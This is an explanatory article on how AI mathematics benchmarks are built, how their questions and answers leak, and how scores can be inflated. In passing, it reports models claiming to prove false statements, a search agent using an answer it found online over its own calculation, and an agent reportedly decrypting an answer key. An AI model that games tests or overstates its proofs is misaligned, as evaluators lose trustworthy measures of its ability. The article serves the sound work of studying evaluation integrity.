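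The conversion can also change the question. The question printed in the paper for this theorem leaves out the word "shallow". For n = 4, six permutations meet the remaining conditions, including 3412, which is not shallow, but the official answer gives five. Models also receive the text before the theorem, so they might guess what the question should have said. The researchers checked their mathematics questions by hand and removed about 6% as poor.

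OpenAI's o3 did best on the questions from mathematics papers, with 49%. Its accuracy ranged from 97.5% on easy questions to 27.9% on hard ones. These scores are more exposed to contamination than the method requires. Some of the mathematics and computer science papers dated from 2022, and none of the computer science papers was newer than October 2023, so models tested in 2025 could well have been trained on them. *RealMath* is more useful as a way to produce new questions, about 70 a month, than as a clean measurement of the models it tested.

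Multiple-choice questions can include some of the theorems that *RealMath* has to leave out, because an option can be a whole statement. *LiveMathematicianBench*, by He, Yu and colleagues, covers 13 logical types of theorem, including existence and uniqueness theorems. They take the theorems from papers published after the models' stated training cutoffs and use proof outlines to write plausible wrong options. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 43.5%, compared with 20% for guessing.

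But a model can sometimes recognise the right option without working it out. In a version of the test that He and colleagues designed to prevent this, Gemini's score fell to 17.6%, lower than random guessing would be expected to achieve, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 30.6%. Much of Gemini's original score therefore probably came from clues in the options.

MathArena uses new papers in three ways, each of which keeps a different part of the research:

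| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out | Best score, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath | Give the exact answer to a question based on a paper's abstract | The proof, and results without an exact answer | 74% |
| BrokenArXiv | Avoid claiming to prove a statement that the team has made false | Any test of whether it could prove the true version | 72% |
| ArXivLean | Write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check it | Results that are hard to express in Lean | 17% |

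GPT-5.5 had the top score on all three, though on ArXivLean it tied with GPT-5.4 at 17%. That score may understate how many of the theorems it could prove in ordinary language, because a Lean proof can need thousands of lines of code, partly to build up mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean.

On BrokenArXiv, GPT-5.4 scored only 38% and many models scored below 20%. The models usually claimed to prove the false statement, much as the first models did with the USAMO problems they could not solve. A test that graded only final answers would not detect this failure, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model for research. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 66% on ArXivMath but 16% on BrokenArXiv.

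### How long new material stays new

The date on a paper is weaker evidence that its content is new than the date of a contest. Olympiad organisers keep their problems secret until the exam, but mathematicians give talks about their results and send drafts to colleagues, sometimes months before they post a paper. A result may also follow easily from an older one. MathArena has a language model check whether each question can be answered from earlier work, and then a person reviews it, but either could miss a draft or lecture note.

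MathArena gives models no tools on ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv, because they could otherwise look up the papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that this makes the tests less realistic, since people who use models for research often let them search.

Every new generation of models also needs new questions, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. Researchers can use human results to correct for this in contests, as MathArena did with the AIME, but no group of mathematicians has taken ArXivMath. Running old and new models on the same questions would also work, but MathArena finds it too expensive to run every model on every test, so it stops testing older models and estimates their missing scores from other models' results.

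## What do private problem sets and unsolved problems add?

A new contest is a clean test of the models that exist when it takes place, but the next year's contest has different problems, so comparing scores from the two requires a correction for difficulty. If the owner of a test never publishes the questions, testers can use the same ones for years. They can then compare a model from 2024 with a model from 2026 on identical problems, without that correction.

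### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a private set of mathematics problems, in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. Mathematicians wrote the problems from scratch. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) estimated that an expert would typically need hours or days to solve each one. Models at the time solved less than 2% of them.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set now has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI has published twelve, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4, so that outsiders can see what the problems are like. Reported scores normally come from the other 326.

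A program marks the answers, so each problem has to ask for a definite object, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, instead of a proof. The model can use up to a million tokens to reason and run Python code. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer and must run within 30 seconds. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing.

With this kind of marking, a lucky guess scores as much as a solution. Coin tosses would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. A problem is much harder to guess when the answer could be any of a huge number of values. For example, a writer can ask exactly how many solutions an equation has in a range chosen to give an eight-digit answer, rather than whether it has finitely many solutions.

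FrontierMath's answers are hard to guess by chance, but a model can still make an informed guess. For example, nobody would guess by chance that the *RealMath* formula for permutations gives 250,001 when n is 1,000, but a model could get that answer by spotting the pattern in small cases, without proving the formula. FrontierMath therefore tests only whether a model can find the right answer, while First Proof also requires a proof.

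FrontierMath scores are now close to the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so the hardest tier was no harder for this model than the rest. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that its model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which is equivalent to missing one of the 41 unpublished problems. Keeping problems private protects a test from contamination, but doesn't keep it difficult as models improve. It also keeps scores comparable only while the questions stay the same, and Epoch AI corrected many of them in June 2026.

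Mathematicians can write new questions, but these may not stay hard for long either. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions with known answers, mostly at a three-day workshop in Leipzig. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 41 questions remained unsolved after five models had tried each one once. Twenty runs by each of three models reduced this to 16, and three runs by each of two models that reason for longer reduced it to 2. This count is generous to the models, because a question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 3% chance of solving a question on each attempt would have an 84% chance of solving it at least once in 60 attempts (1 − 0.97<sup>60</sup>).

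### Other ways to hide a test

ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, has public, semi-private and private questions. In its first two versions, a question shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Developers can practise on the public questions. The organisers use the semi-private ones to test commercial models over the internet, so the companies' computers receive them. They reserve the private ones for contest entries that run offline.

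The leading commercial models run only on their owners' computers, so they are never tested on the private questions, which are the best protected. But having both semi-private and private sets makes leaks easier to detect. If the two sets are equally hard, a system that does much better on the semi-private one may have been exposed to its questions before.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3, the model must navigate unfamiliar environments, and efficiency counts toward its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, using a harness in which OpenAI had changed two settings. OpenAI lists 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

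CritPt, a test made of unpublished research problems in physics, withholds the answers but not the questions. A tester gives the problems to a model and sends the model's answers to a server, which marks them. A company can therefore test an unreleased model without giving anyone else access to it. But a developer can still train a model on another model's answers to the questions. The marks can also reveal answers. If a tester changes one answer and resubmits the set, the new total may show whether the change was right, so the server has to limit the number of attempts or the detail in the marks.

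The Soohak mathematics benchmark is meant to stay private only for a time. In *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain that they built it for an elimination round in a South Korean government competition between AI developers. They paid between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted question and told contributors not to paste questions into public chatbots. At most two reviewers saw a question before its author agreed to include it.

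The hardest part of Soohak, Challenge, has 340 problems at graduate or research level. Some contributors based theirs on specialised papers. One said that a single paper used to be enough for a hard problem, but that as models got better at searching, writers increasingly had to combine ideas from several.

A problem can require original work and still have an answer that is easy to guess. In one sample problem, the task is to find how many copies of a four-dimensional building block are needed to make a space that can contain a certain three-dimensional shape. The contributor thought that solving it would probably require strengthening a known proof in a way nobody had published. If the strengthened result holds, the shape fits inside an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, so the answer is 0, which a model could easily guess.

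Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on Challenge, at 30.4%, followed by GPT-5 at 26.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10.4%, and 124 of the problems were not solved by any model. These results are out of date. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5 scored less than 10% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, where Fable 5 later scored 88%. Part of that rise may be due to the corrected questions, but current models would probably do much better on Soohak too.

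The best open-weight model, Kimi 2.5, scored 13.9%. Son and colleagues suggest that open-weight models are less reliable on unpublished mathematics. However, they had screened submissions for Challenge on large open-weight models and kept the ones those models failed. Two of those models, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120B, also appear in the results, and their scores of 8.0% and 11.3% are low partly because of this selection. Kimi 2.5 is not in the screening panel they describe, so its score is better evidence for their suggestion.

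Another 99 questions in Soohak have no proper answer, because they contain a contradiction, lack an assumption or allow several answers. A model earns credit only if it identifies the fault. GLM-5, an open-weight model, had the best score, at 49.5%. Larger models and longer reasoning raised scores on Challenge but did not have the same effect on these questions.

Son and colleagues also gave 79 of the problems, both easier and harder, to five teams of five people, who had about four and a half hours and could use any tools except AI. Of these problems, 50.6% were solved by at least one team, compared with 60.8% by Gemini 3 Pro. The team of researchers did worse than the best undergraduate teams, which had olympiad experience. The time limit probably favoured people used to contests, so the comparison does not show how specialists would do with days for each problem.

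The team planned to release all the questions in late 2026 and to test models on request until then. There was no sign of a release by early December. Once the questions are public, outsiders can check them, but developers may train later models on them.

### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem doesn't need to be kept secret, because no one has an answer that could leak. But a marker also has no answer to compare a model's with. Epoch AI has two tests made of unsolved problems, and they deal with this in different ways.

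The first, FrontierMath: Open Problems, asks for things that are hard to find but easy to check. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a table H with 668 rows and 668 columns in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two different rows agree in exactly half of their places. In symbols,

HHᵀ = 668 I,

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped and I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. There are 2<sup>446,224</sup> ways to fill in the table, so trying them all is hopeless. But a computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

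The pilot version had 14 problems, which mathematicians contributed from their own research. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces the pilot, gives the contributors' guesses at how long the best-placed mathematician would need to work full time to have an even chance of success. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the contributors warned that these figures might be no better than noise. Epoch AI expanded the test to 50 problems in July 2026 and grades them by importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

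Even when a solution is clearly correct, it can be hard to decide whether to credit people or AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page and change log record that in August an Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally counted this as solved by AI. The same month, a team used AI to help solve a problem about the symmetries of polynomials, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and machine contributions. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

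Most open problems do not fit this format, because they ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check. The checking programs can also be wrong. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their checkers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

### FrontierMath Erdős

The other test requires proofs written in Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Its 68 problems come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions that Paul Erdős posed or studied. In August 2026, 652 of the site's 1,217 problems were open. Many of these had attracted little attention and were likely to be easy, so Bloom chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A problem qualified only if its solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

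The model receives each problem as a statement in Lean and has to prove or disprove it. A separate program checks that the proof matches the statement exactly and adds no assumptions. The model gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models at the launch on 1 September. All five had done well on FrontierMath's hardest tier:

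| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% (2 of 68) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath was therefore a poor guide to how often it could solve an important open problem under these conditions. Some of the gap is due to the conditions, because FrontierMath does not require a proof. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, on distances between points, with an 18-page proof. Translating that proof into Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, most of them to prove one deep result that it relied on.

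In the same run, GPT-6 Astra solved a third problem, but it did not count towards the score because its $405 cost exceeded the spending limit. This was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

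Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different settings. These raised the number of solved problems to five, and the total cost from about $20,000 for the official run to more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, all failed.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including those five. Many of these solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so it does not mean that any model scored 25%.

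### What a failure means

When a model fails on a private problem set, the tester knows that a solution exists, as long as the answer key is right. A failure on an open problem is harder to interpret, because the problem may be beyond any current method or may need only a little more time or money. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, the object that a problem asks for may not exist, or may be too large for the checking program to confirm. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the program could confirm. In a set of 50, that would be 5 to 20 problems, and nobody knows which ones, so even a perfect system might solve only 30.

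FrontierMath Erdős reduces this risk by also giving a model the point if it proves that a conjecture is false. A few conjectures might still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's basic assumptions, and a model might find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

Experts cannot reliably tell in advance how hard an open problem will be for a machine. Problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, had looked hard because people had failed to solve it, and Bloom picked it as one of the most difficult and interesting. In all six of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra proved the opposite of what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected. The argument is elementary, and one attempt cost only $47.

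A success is much more informative than a failure, although it does not by itself show that the method is new.

### The missing denominator

Before these tests existed, AI companies announced solutions to open problems but, as Terence Tao complained, did not report failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such announcements as a numerator without a denominator. Solving three problems is impressive if a model tried ten, but much less so if it tried a thousand.

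With a fixed list of problems, testers can calculate a success rate, because they choose the problems first, try every model on all of them and report the failures. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems, or 3%. At $300 per attempt, each solution cost roughly $10,000. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that Tao's earlier systematic check of open Erdős problems found a success rate of only 1–2%, mostly on the easier ones.

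OpenAI did disclose how many problems it tried for its October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed. An earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so these rates don't mean much unless readers know which problems a company tried and how hard it tried. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them, so it is difficult to judge how much people helped with the rest.

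Bloom's list was public a month before that release, so it offers a check on problems that OpenAI did not select. Of the 63 problems that Epoch AI's own attempts had left unsolved, others had solved 12 (19%) by the end of October. OpenAI's release can have added at most that share.

An open list also becomes less useful over time, because published solutions can enter the training data of later models. FrontierMath: Open Problems therefore retires a problem once someone solves it, and it does not give models percentage scores. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out the problems solved before a new model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. But this would remove every problem that an earlier model had solved by then. If a model trained in 2027 faced only the 51 problems still open in late October, all the models tested before then would score zero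 on them. Solving even one would put the new model ahead of GPT-6 Astra, regardless of which was more capable. A private set avoids this because old and new models can both earn points on the same questions.

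## How does withheld material leak?

A private problem set can be used for years if it stays private, and an unpublished proof has to stay unpublished at least until the test is over. Material can leak without being stolen. An author may forget about an old web page, or a tester may give the questions to the company whose model is being tested. Scores can also reveal information about a hidden test, even if no outsider reads the questions.

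### Traces the authors left online

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released the ten February problems and stated that the answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum. Nine days later, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reported two exceptions. A sketch of a proof of Problem 1 was already on its author's website, and a proof nearly identical to that of Problem 9 already existed. In their comments, the organisers confirm the first report but describe the second more cautiously.

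Problem 1 of First Proof, contributed by Martin Hairer, is to determine whether adding a fixed smooth function to a certain random field from quantum physics leaves the same events with probability zero. The answer is no. Hairer had posted a note with a very short sketch of the argument on his homepage some time earlier. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted this note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof. The note revealed the answer but not the full argument, which First Proof requires. It would have been enough for full marks on a test that marks only final answers, such as FrontierMath.

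Problem 9, by Joe Kileel, is a variant of a theorem he had published with two colleagues in 2024. The problem uses four-way arrays of numbers instead of three-way ones. Kileel writes that a model that found and understood the paper would have had a head start. The best machine solution used the same equations as his but justified them differently, so the model did not simply copy a proof. The prompt told the model not to search the web, but it may still have read the paper in training.

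The organisers also found a trace that Howlett does not mention. Problem 10 asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations. A model gave a better method than the one the problem's author, Tammy Kolda, had in mind. Kolda then searched for the key phrase and found the main idea in an earlier paper.

The obvious safeguard, searching the web before setting a problem, can miss relevant work. Kolda, for example, could not have searched for a method she had not thought of. The organisers had also tried about 20 candidate questions on AI models, partly to see whether the models would find answers the authors did not know about, but Problems 1 and 10 still got through.

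Public models solved only Problems 9 and 10 in the organisers' trials. An unreleased OpenAI model solved the same two before any others, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The published material may have helped, or these may simply have been the two easiest problems.

Under the February format, people could also share their attempts online for eight days before the answers came out, so a model with web access that tried a problem late in that period could have read other people's solutions. In June the organisers prevented this by running every system before they published the problems.

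### What encryption and hashing prove

First Proof encrypted its February answers so that nobody could read them without a key. This let the organisers post the answers in advance without revealing them, and so show that they had not changed them after seeing the models' output.

A hash commitment does the same job without publishing the answer in any form. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

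A commitment takes five steps:

1. The author writes the answer in a file and adds a long random string.
2. The author computes the file's hash and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date.
3. The test takes place.
4. The author publishes the file, including the random string.
5. Anyone who wants to check computes the hash of the file and compares it with the published one.

If the two hashes match, the author had exactly this file by the date of the hash. The random string matters when the answer is short. An eight-digit number has at most 100 million possibilities, so without the random string a computer could quickly hash them all and find the match.

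A matching hash does not show that the answer is right. *A Proof of the Third and Cubic Borwein Conjectures* (2026), a computer-assisted proof, comes with a list of SHA-256 hashes and a warning that the list identifies the files but does not certify the reasoning.

A matching hash does not show that nobody else saw the answer. An author could email the file to a friend on Sunday and publish its hash on Monday. Encryption has the same limit. In February, Hairer's proof was in an encrypted file while a sketch of it was on his homepage.

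### Questions typed into a chatbot

To test a commercial model, researchers have to give the company their questions. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how much test data had reached OpenAI this way in ChatGPT's first year. At the time, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but it said it did not train on what programs sent through its developer interface. The team found 212 papers that had run GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 90 of them had used the website. Together, those 90 papers had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets.

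This total counts what OpenAI could have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that it used. The total is also rough. It may be too high, because the team assumed that researchers had used a whole dataset unless their paper stated otherwise. But it leaves out the informal trials that researchers run before an experiment and seldom report.

Some of this material could teach a model more than a copy on the web would. Researchers usually sent each question with instructions for the task, and some also sent the right answers. Balloccu and colleagues consider leaks that include the answers the worst kind. They cite a study in which ChatGPT improved, after updates, on test data it had already received, though the updates might have improved its results even without that data.

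Use of the website fell quickly after OpenAI opened its developer interface to everyone in March 2023, but some researchers kept using the website, often because it was free.

By 2026 testers were more careful. Before the February batch, the First Proof organisers turned off the setting that lets companies train on chats. By their reading of the terms, Google still kept chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. Google could keep a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer had looked at it. The organisers tried to keep the answers private throughout, but they had tested questions over several weeks, so OpenAI may still have held some of those questions when the batch came out.

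For the June test, the organisers required providers to promise zero data retention, which ruled out screening with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Contributors screened their problems between 23 and 30 April through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. If they had also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI could have stored the problems about a month before the test. Excluding it avoided this possible leak, but the organisers then could not tell in advance how hard the set was for one of the strongest public models.

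OpenAI received the problems anyway when the test began on 28 May. This hardly mattered, because Abouzaid and colleagues published the whole batch on 10 June. The owner of a private set that has to last for years is in a weaker position, because every test of a commercial model sends the questions out again. Each time, the owner has to trust the provider to delete them, which an outsider cannot check.

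### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secret

Ideally, a test would hide its questions from the company that made the model and hide the model from the test's owner. Running a model offline, as ARC-AGI does with contest entries, protects the questions, but companies do not hand over their most valuable models to be tested this way.

One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that works on data even the computer's owner cannot read. The company would load its model in encrypted form, the tester would load the questions, and only the score would come out. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the program inside the enclave reveals only the score. Cryptographers also have methods for computing on encrypted data without a special chip, but these are very slow for large models.

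Recent research has made progress on the related problem of proving which model gave an answer. In *Sable* (2026), a developer first commits to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), much as an author commits to a file. The developer can then attach a proof that those weights produced a given output. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30.5 billion weights, a proof covering 4,096 tokens takes 85 seconds, 41 times as long as the model needs to read them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves work by proving only a random sample of the steps. It reaches models with 70 billion weights, though the complete check was not run at that size.

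Such proofs could stop a company from entering one model in a private test and selling another. They would not hide the questions from the company, because it still runs the model on its own computers.

### Answers found during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with answers on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. In one case, an agent discarded the result of its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

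The agents did better on these questions than on the rest, but the questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. These questions make up only 3.4% of the test, so the drop lowers the overall score by about half a point (0.034 × 15). But the leading models can be so close on this exam that a single point changes their order.

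Blocking one site does not remove copies elsewhere, such as examples quoted in papers and blogs. The team also limited searches to pages from before the exam's release, and scores fell below those from unrestricted searches. This suggests that later pages had raised the scores. However, date filters are unreliable, as backtests of forecasting systems have shown.

The owner of a dataset on Hugging Face can require people to request access, but anyone who gets access can upload an open copy. The agents found open copies of Humanity's Last Exam that third parties had posted.

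Some owners put a marker, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the marker and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the first half of the marker and check whether it produces the second. If it does, it was almost certainly trained on the marker, though not necessarily on the questions. Failing this test doesn't rule out training on the file, because the model may not have memorised the marker. The method also depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when someone copies the questions without the marker.

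A year after Han's study, Wang and colleagues checked three commercial agents on the first 100 questions of MedQA, which come from American medical licensing exams:

| Agent | Questions for which it opened a page with the question and answer | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 93% | 92% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | 87% | Not available |

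Leaks can be very common and still have little effect on a score. Gemini found leaked answers to most of the questions, but search raised its score by only two points because Gemini could already answer nearly all of them without searching.

Restricting a search to selected sources prevents leakage only if the test's sources are not among them. Valyu seems to search selected sources, such as the medical database PubMed, rather than the open web. This protected it from leakage on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles.

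Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search, and publishing the searches and the pages visited so that others can look for leaks. The agents' developers would have to cooperate, because commercial systems usually return only a summary and a list of links.

Testers can also remove leaks after running a test. Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and identified 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the problems. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Testers can remove only the leaks they notice, and Anthropic had missed these on its first check. Capable agents have also sought out scoring material themselves, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6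 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

Cutting off the internet stops a model from searching, but the model can still recall what it learned in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp problems without search tools. Some of those answers may come from memorised test material and some from ordinary knowledge, and the score does not separate the two. A test without search is also less like real research.

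In June, as a compromise, First Proof let its machines fetch papers but accept incoming connections only from the operator. Jiang and colleagues note that in October three of the five systems searched the web. Allowing web search is reasonable when the answers are unpublished, but Hairer's note shows that organisers cannot be certain that they are unpublished.

### Learning a hidden set from its scores

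Suppose a hidden test has ten yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who has never seen them fills in answer sheets by tossing a coin. A single sheet has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If the competitor submits 40 sheets and keeps the best, that sheet has an 89% chance of getting at least eight right (1 − 0.945<sup>40</sup>), but it would do no better than chance on ten new questions.

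Combining the sheets works even better. On a hidden test with 100 yes-or-no questions, a competitor can submit 100 random sheets and reverse all the answers on any sheet that scores below 50%. The sheets then average about 54%, and taking the majority answer to each question gets about 79% right, or about 94% with 400 sheets. The competitor has not read any of the questions and would still get about 50% on new ones.

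A hidden part of the data that developers use only for testing is known as a holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why using one repeatedly is risky. If someone fixes all the entries before seeing any scores, it is easy to allow for their number. For k such entries and n questions, the chance that any score is more than ε from the entry's true accuracy is at most

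2k exp(−2ε²n).

This no longer holds once people use earlier scores to choose new entries. With 101 entries and 100 questions, the formula puts the chance of any score being off by 29 points at about one in 100,000. But the majority vote's score is routinely off by that much, because the vote was built using the scores of the other entries.

Kaggle limits how often people can submit to its contests and how precisely it reports their scores. It also calculates the public ranking on one part of the hidden data and the final ranking on another. The final ranking is more trustworthy, but the public one can still be inflated. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) calculate that the public ranking's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

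Their alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 10 points, someone who starts at 50% can see the score rise at most five times, however many sheets they submit, so they learn very little from each one. The worst-case error is roughly proportional to

(log k / n)<sup>1/3</sup>,

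where k is the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this by about a quarter. An error that grows with the square root of k would become ten times as large.

Any per-competitor limit fails if one person can open many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder then needs a hidden set that grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the Ladder to each place in the ranking instead of each team, which does not rely on people having only one account.

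Dwork and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for researchers who check their own work on a holdout set. Their program compares a result on the training data with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the program only confirms that they are. If they differ, it gives the holdout result with random noise added. A researcher can then run very many checks, as long as not too many of them reveal a difference.

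These calculations are for the worst case, and ordinary competitors may do much less damage. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to the submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, they got almost the same ranking as Kaggle, because the competitors had hardly overfitted the hidden data.

A company that scores many versions of a model on a private benchmark is like a Kaggle competitor who makes many submissions. If 20 versions can each solve half of the questions of a certain kind, the best will score about 59% on a test of 100 such questions by luck, assuming their errors are independent. The test's owner can limit how many versions it scores for each company, or publish every score instead of only the best. But a strict limit makes it harder for honest developers to find out what works.

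### Practice on lookalikes

Developers can prepare for a private test without obtaining anything secret. They can write problems in the same style, or have a model write them, and train on those. For FrontierMath they have the twelve published problems to imitate. (Its funder, OpenAI, also has agreed access to some of the problems and solutions.)

Abouzaid and colleagues point out that FrontierMath's short, checkable answers suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the right answers. Such answers make the test easy to mark, but they also make it easy to train a model on similar problems. Abouzaid and colleagues do not claim that any company has done this.

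Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on rewritten test questions also raised scores on questions left out of the training. But they worked from the real questions, and a developer with only twelve examples to imitate would probably gain less.

Encryption, zero data retention and offline testing do not stop a developer from training a model on lookalike questions, because the developer does not need the hidden questions to do so. Marker strings do not help either, since newly written problems do not contain them. The test's owner can make the test harder to practise for by changing the format between rounds or asking for proofs instead of short answers, but developers can also train models on proofs. Some of what a model learns from lookalikes is real skill, just as a student who works through past exams learns some mathematics. To find out how much of it is real skill, a tester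 could give the model problems of similar difficulty in a format it is unlikely to have practised.

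## Who grades the answers, and what do they stand to gain?

Almost anyone can mark a public exam using its answer key, but marking a proof of an unpublished theorem takes someone who knows the field. In a narrow field, the few qualified people often include the person who set the problem and people who build AI systems. First Proof's organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each June problem. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Abouzaid counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings of that batch.

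Even with the author's solution in hand, referees have to use their judgement. Problem 3 in June concerned a set of weights that add up to 1, each kept with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which the kept weights have at least a probability p of adding up to p or more. The contributors had only a partial answer, a proof that this holds for every p up to 10<sup>−46</sup>. ProofCouncil's partial answer was different: it proved the claim for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for some other fractions, and showed that it can fail for any other p between 1/3 and 1. The referees could not tell from the contributors' solution whether this was good enough. Abouzaid and colleagues report that all three recommended minor revisions, which counted as a pass.

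When marking depends on judgement, the marker's interests matter. A developer wants its model to score well, and its competitors benefit when the model's answers fail. A company that pays for a test may get to see the questions. A problem's author may care how hard the problem looks, or whether solutions credit their earlier work.

### Companies marking their own proofs

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten of First Proof's February problems as soon as the organisers released the solutions. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave six of the attempts a high chance of being correct, and that mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. Six days later, OpenAI accepted that its proof of Problem 2 was wrong, citing the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. It still thought at least five proofs were probably right, based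 on feedback from experts it did not name.

OpenAI also disclosed that its staff, besides choosing between attempts, sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. Staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them. They also had the model and ChatGPT exchange drafts for checking, formatting and style. OpenAI published sample prompts that imitate these exchanges but not a full record, so outsiders cannot tell how much the help contributed.

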